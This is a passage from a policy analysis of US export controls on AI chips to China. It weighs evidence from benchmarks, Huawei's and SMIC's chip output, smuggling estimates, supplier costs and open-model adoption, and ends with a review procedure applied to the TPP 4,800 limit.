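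However, Chinese companies did not build those models with Chinese chips alone. In the commentary *AI*, Parekh (2026) lists three American sources of help: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in nearby countries, and distillation, in which Chinese developers trained their own models on the outputs of American ones. Distillation lets a company copy some of a model's abilities with far less computing power than it took to create them. A strong Chinese model may therefore show that the controls leak or don't cover distillation, without showing that chips don't matter.

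Benchmark results also lag behind changes in export controls, because a model released today was built with chips that its developer bought a year or more ago, some of them before the latest rule. Benchmarks have a maximum score, so the gap between two good models has to shrink as both approach it. A benchmark also tests only one copy of a model, so it can't show whether the developer has enough chips to serve ten million users or only ten thousand.

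A widening gap between American and Chinese models would be just as hard to interpret. Parekh writes that in November 2026 the US government and American AI companies moved against all three sources of help at once. If Chinese models fall behind in 2027, nobody will be able to tell from their scores how much of the gap is due to chips and how much to distillation.

### How much computing power China has

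Chip production is easier to connect to the controls. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia this year. The full report from Epoch AI measures this in H100-equivalents, a chip's TPP divided by that of Nvidia's H100. It puts Huawei's 1.5 million chips at 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's 5.9 million chips at 23 million. Huawei's total is just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the upper end of the error range.

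The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also put the figure at 4 percent for 2026, although it assumed that Huawei would make 2 million chips. It projected a fall to 2 percent in 2027.

These estimates show how far behind Huawei is, but Huawei might have been behind without any controls. The evidence that the controls contributed comes from what limits production. Epoch AI finds that the main limits are high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the density of SMIC's transistors, and the United States and its allies restrict both the memory and the machines that would make denser transistors. A shortage of engineers or customers would have suggested a different cause.

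Huawei's output also makes China look more independent than it is. Epoch AI estimates that 430,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips are Ascend 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and another 80,000 are newer chips with smuggled memory. Weighted by TPP, those two groups provide about 43 percent of Huawei's computing output for the year.

Officials should also be careful with SMIC's published capacity, which is counted in eight-inch wafers and includes old processes. The company reported 1.12 million wafers a month in September, up 10 percent in a year. Patel and colleagues put its capacity at 7 nm and below at 60,000 of the larger 12-inch wafers a month in 2026, rising to 80,000 in 2027. A 12-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area of an eight-inch one, so the 2026 estimate is equivalent to about an eighth of the reported total.

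Market share is an even worse guide, because it can rise while the supply of chips falls. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* reports figures from the research firm IDC. Of the roughly 4 million AI cards sold in China in 2025, Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million and Nvidia shipped 2.2 million. If all imports had stopped, the Chinese share would have jumped from 41 to 100 percent, while the number of cards fell by 59 percent. Analysts now expect Chinese chips to supply 90 percent of the market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. A 90 percent share would show independence only if the market were also getting enough chips.

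Smuggling is the largest gap in the figures. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. With its share of the server and cooling, an H100 needs around 1.5 kilowatts, so:

1,500,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.5 = about 1 million H100s

That is more than Huawei's whole output for 2026, though the smuggled chips arrived over a longer period. (If many were newer chips, which do more work per watt, the total would be higher still.)

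Nanos and colleagues base their total partly on public trade data and partly on private sources. In the public data, China reports 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. Taiwan records where it ships goods, while China records where they were made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. The trade category also includes ordinary servers, but Nanos and colleagues argue that average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 point to AI servers. Even without the private sources, the trade figures show that officials can't measure China's computing power from export records alone.

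### "Whack-a-Chip" and software that saves computing power

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) argued that controls on hardware were futile because better software could make up for weaker chips. Its main example was Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, an open model released in November 2024 that did very well on benchmarks. The paper relied on Tencent's published code and documentation rather than on chip tests. The published material stated that Tencent had trained the model on Nvidia's H20, which was then legal to sell to China.

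They also tried to work out from the code alone which chips Tencent used. The code relied on Nvidia's software for linking chips, which ruled out AMD. It used a 16-bit number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100's generation, which ruled out older chips. It also let chips read each other's memory directly, a feature Nvidia restricts to data-centre products. That left a few possibilities, including the A100, the H100 and the H20, and they couldn't tell from the code which of these Tencent had used.

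Gupta and colleagues concluded that Chinese developers could get around performance thresholds with efficient training methods. Tencent had used a model design that activates only part of the network for each token, numbers stored in fewer bits, and a Microsoft library that splits a model across many chips. The paper recommended that the government follow Chinese code and publications closely and train its own models on limited hardware to find out what China could do.

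The criticism of thresholds has held up well. The United States restricted the H20 five months later, then changed its mind, and its January 2026 rule added memory bandwidth and a quota. The broader claim about hardware looks weaker now, for three reasons:

- The H20 is an American chip. Tencent's model showed that the 2023 threshold let useful chips through, and it would have been much better evidence of futility if Tencent had used Chinese ones. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, Epoch AI reports, it couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers present, and it went back to Nvidia.
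- The paper gave the H20 three-quarters of the H100's performance. For the arithmetic that dominates training, the real figure is about 15 percent, so a job for 1,000 H100s would take nearly 6,700 H20s. Software can reduce that cost but doesn't remove it.
- American companies can use the same methods. If a new technique doubles what every chip can do, a company with 25 times as many chips still has 25 times the capacity.

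Efficiency matters most when a country needs to reach a fixed level of ability, such as a model good enough for a particular weapon. The paper's argument is still strong in that case, because each gain in efficiency lowers the number of chips required. The argument is weaker when the aim is to keep a lead.

Monitoring Chinese AI by reading published code takes few resources, but it depends on companies continuing to publish. The website of one Tencent project disappeared, and a later paper by the same team, apparently on the same project, no longer mentioned Tencent.

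### What the controls cost suppliers

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* is the main evidence that chip companies have coped well. It sorted the 30 companies in a chip-industry stock index by what their managers had told investors about the controls. It then compared their research spending and patent filings in the two years before and after both the listing of Huawei in May 2019 and the October 2022 rule.

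| Change over two years | Companies affected | Companies not affected |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending after the 2019 listing | About +30 percent | About +30 percent |
| Patent filings after the 2019 listing | +21 percent | +12 percent |
| Research spending after the 2022 rule | +68 percent | +27 percent |

The study has no patent figures for 2022, because patent offices publish applications about 18 months after filing.

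These results rule out a collapse in research spending, but they can't show that the controls did no harm. The 2022 rule affected companies that sold advanced AI hardware, and demand for that hardware soared soon afterwards. If their research spending would have grown by 80 percent without the rule, then the rule reduced that growth by 12 percentage points, even though it was still much faster than the other group's. CSIS acknowledges the AI boom and government subsidies as possible explanations, and recommends regular studies of the economic impact.

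The evidence from share prices is less encouraging. CEPA's *US-China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* cites an analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that export controls had reduced the market value of American suppliers by $130 billion. Those companies also had lower profits, less bank lending and fewer employees afterwards. This kind of study compares the change in a company's share price with the change expected from movements in the wider market. It is better at isolating the effect of an announcement, because little else changes in a few days, but it measures the losses investors expected, which may differ from the actual losses. The analysis also covered controls in all industries since 1997, and most of the companies affected had no AI boom to offset their losses.

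*Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) uses an economic model to estimate that American companies would lose $77 billion in chip industry sales in the first year after a complete break with China. The current controls are far less drastic, so this figure is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of past losses. In the same model, companies in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan would gain about $62 billion, and mainland Chinese companies only $9 billion. On these estimates, most of what American companies lose in the first year would go to allied competitors, which makes allied cooperation important for limiting the cost of controls as well as for making them effective.

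### Substitution and open models in China

CEPA also cites a study of Chinese companies under American controls on dual-use technology between 2007 and 2019, which found that manufacturers responded with more high-quality innovations. This supports the view that controls encourage substitution, but the study period ends three years before the controls on AI chips began. Innovation is also several steps away from production, so Chinese companies could patent hundreds of improvements to lithography and still be unable to make an EUV machine.

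Government funding is a more direct sign, though its cause is uncertain. In May 2024 China announced a $47.5 billion chip fund. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* points out that this was the third round of state investment in a decade, and that the first two came before the October 2022 rule. The controls therefore didn't start the programme, though they may have made the third round larger.

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) argue in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that the controls made open models more valuable to China, because developers can run and adapt them without foreign permission. To test this, they counted how often developers copied, or "forked", AI projects on GitHub in the weeks around four American policy events. For projects related to language models, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project among developers classed as Chinese and by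 0.012 among those classed as American.

The comparison has several weaknesses. The study infers a developer's country from the time of day, and assigns 18 of the 24 hours to China. If it uses universal time, as GitHub's records do, it counts the whole European working day and most of the American morning as Chinese. Other events also happened in the same weeks. DeepSeek released its V3 model 24 days after the December 2024 rule, which would have increased forks even without the rule. One of the four events the study compares, the CHIPS and Science Act, was mainly a subsidy law.

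Jin and colleagues rightly describe their result as an association. Their finding that Chinese researchers wrote relatively more about saving computing power after 2022 is consistent with the same explanation, and a shortage of chips is a plausible reason for it. But open models don't make China independent in hardware. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1, two of the most influential open models, on Nvidia's H800.

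### Less computing power now, more independence later

*US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, includes both main readings of this evidence. A telecoms analyst expects the gap between the best American and Chinese models to last for quite some time. Another analyst says the halt in shipments of Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H200, could speed up the move to Chinese chips. Investors seem to agree with the second analyst, since Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026) reported a surge in the shares of Chinese suppliers.

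Researchers are similarly divided. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes faster adoption of Chinese equipment and products as the controls' main effect. Branstetter (2024), in *Export Controls and US-China Technology Competition in an Interdependent World*, expected the controls to have a limited, short-run effect on the technology gap, and thought Chinese progress could make controls on all but the most sophisticated technologies pointless within a few years. He didn't oppose the controls, but thought admitting more foreign engineers would do more for America's lead. Epoch AI, however, expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

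A rough calculation shows how both readings can be right. It assumes that, without controls, Chinese companies would have bought 15 percent of Nvidia's output. The table compares those purchases with Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei, both in H100-equivalents.

| Year | Purchases from Nvidia without controls | Huawei's output with controls |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3.5 million | 0.9 million |
| 2028 | About 15 million | About 1 million, using only Chinese HBM |
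| 2030, on optimistic assumptions for China | At least 15 million | 12 to 18 million |

In 2028 China would be much worse off under the controls, even if Huawei would have made no chips without them. By 2030 it might have about as much computing power as it would have imported, and would no longer need permission to get it. The 2030 row overstates China's relative position because it assumes Nvidia's output stays at its 2028 level. Smuggling and other Chinese chip designers would narrow the gap in the earlier years. The 15 percent is only a guess, and with a higher figure China would take longer to make up for the lost imports.

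The results in the table are a success if officials expect AI to become decisive by 2028, but they are closer to a failure if the government wants China to rely on American chips in the 2030s.

### A review procedure

Officials should decide how they will judge a control before they see the results, since almost any outcome can look like success afterwards. If Chinese output falls, officials can credit the control, and if it rises, they can say it would have risen faster without the control. On the day they publish a rule, they could record its aim, the indicators for judging it, and two forecasts for each indicator, one with the control and one without. The forecast without the control will be uncertain, but writing it down stops anyone from adjusting it later.

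Review dates should depend on how quickly a control takes effect. A ban on finished chips should affect prices and shipments within six months. A ban on chipmaking tools may take two or three years to affect chip output, so an early review should look at tool deliveries instead.

Each trigger for tightening should lead to a response that fits the problem. If a company designs a chip just below the limit, officials can change the limit. If restricted chips reach China through other countries, a lower limit won't help, and the money is better spent on enforcement. If Chinese factories are making more chips, officials may need to tighten controls on chipmaking tools or memory. Triggers also have to allow for error. Huawei's output could be anywhere up to 6 percent of Nvidia's this year, so a trigger at 5 percent might go off by mistake.

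A control needs separate conditions for its removal, because officials rarely get blamed for keeping a useless one. In the 1980s the Defense Department insisted on restricting personal computers that, as *The Economist* put it, anybody could buy "at a thousand different places". An expiry date helps, because to renew a control officials must show that it still keeps something from the target. The conditions for removal can follow the foreign availability test, with numbers for quality and quantity. They should also include price, because a large price premium means buyers still can't get enough.

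In June 2026 Representative Moylan proposed an amendment in the US House of Representatives that would require the Commerce Department to report in detail on Chinese AI every year. The report would cover chip production, factory yields, total computing power, smuggling and remote access, and would assess how well the controls restrict China's access to AI technology. Its public part would have to include production numbers, which outside researchers could check. The amendment calls for recommendations on strengthening the controls, but not on removing those that have become useless. The SCALE draft's annual measurements are only for setting the next limit.

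### Applying it to the limit on AI chips

The main American limit on AI chips, a TPP of 4,800, has been in force since 2022 and is due for this kind of review. The levels in the table illustrate what officials might have set in advance.

| Question | Level fixed in advance | Reading in late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does China make a better chip in volume? | TPP above 4,800 | Huawei's Ascend 950, about 8,000 | Removal condition met for chips up to Huawei's level |
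| Can it make enough without restricted parts? | 80 percent of demand, two years running | 41 percent of sales in 2025, many with foreign parts | Not met |
| Do Chinese buyers pay about the world price? | Within 10 percent | Four Chinese companies raised prices by 20 to 50 percent | Probably not met |
| Is Huawei catching up with Nvidia? | 10 percent of Nvidia's output | Under 4 percent, 6 at most | No tightening |
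| Are restricted chips getting through? | A quarter of Huawei's yearly output | Roughly as much as Huawei's yearly output, over several years | Tighten enforcement |

The limit no longer denies China performance up to the level of Huawei's chips, because China can reach that level itself. It still blocks much stronger chips that China can't match, such as Nvidia's B300, and it restricts how many chips Chinese companies can get. Both are reasons to keep it if the aim is a lead in computing power. The smuggling estimate is uncertain, but it is far enough above the trigger to justify more inspections and better tracking of servers sent through third countries. Lowering the limit wouldn't stop those servers, because sending them to China without a licence is already illegal.

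Officials could revisit the same five questions in mid-2027, when Huawei should have used up its foreign memory and Chinese HBM production should be larger. If Chinese factories later met the quantity and price conditions for two years, the requirement for chips below Huawei's level would lapse. American companies could then compete for those sales, and licensing staff could focus on the chips that China still couldn't make.
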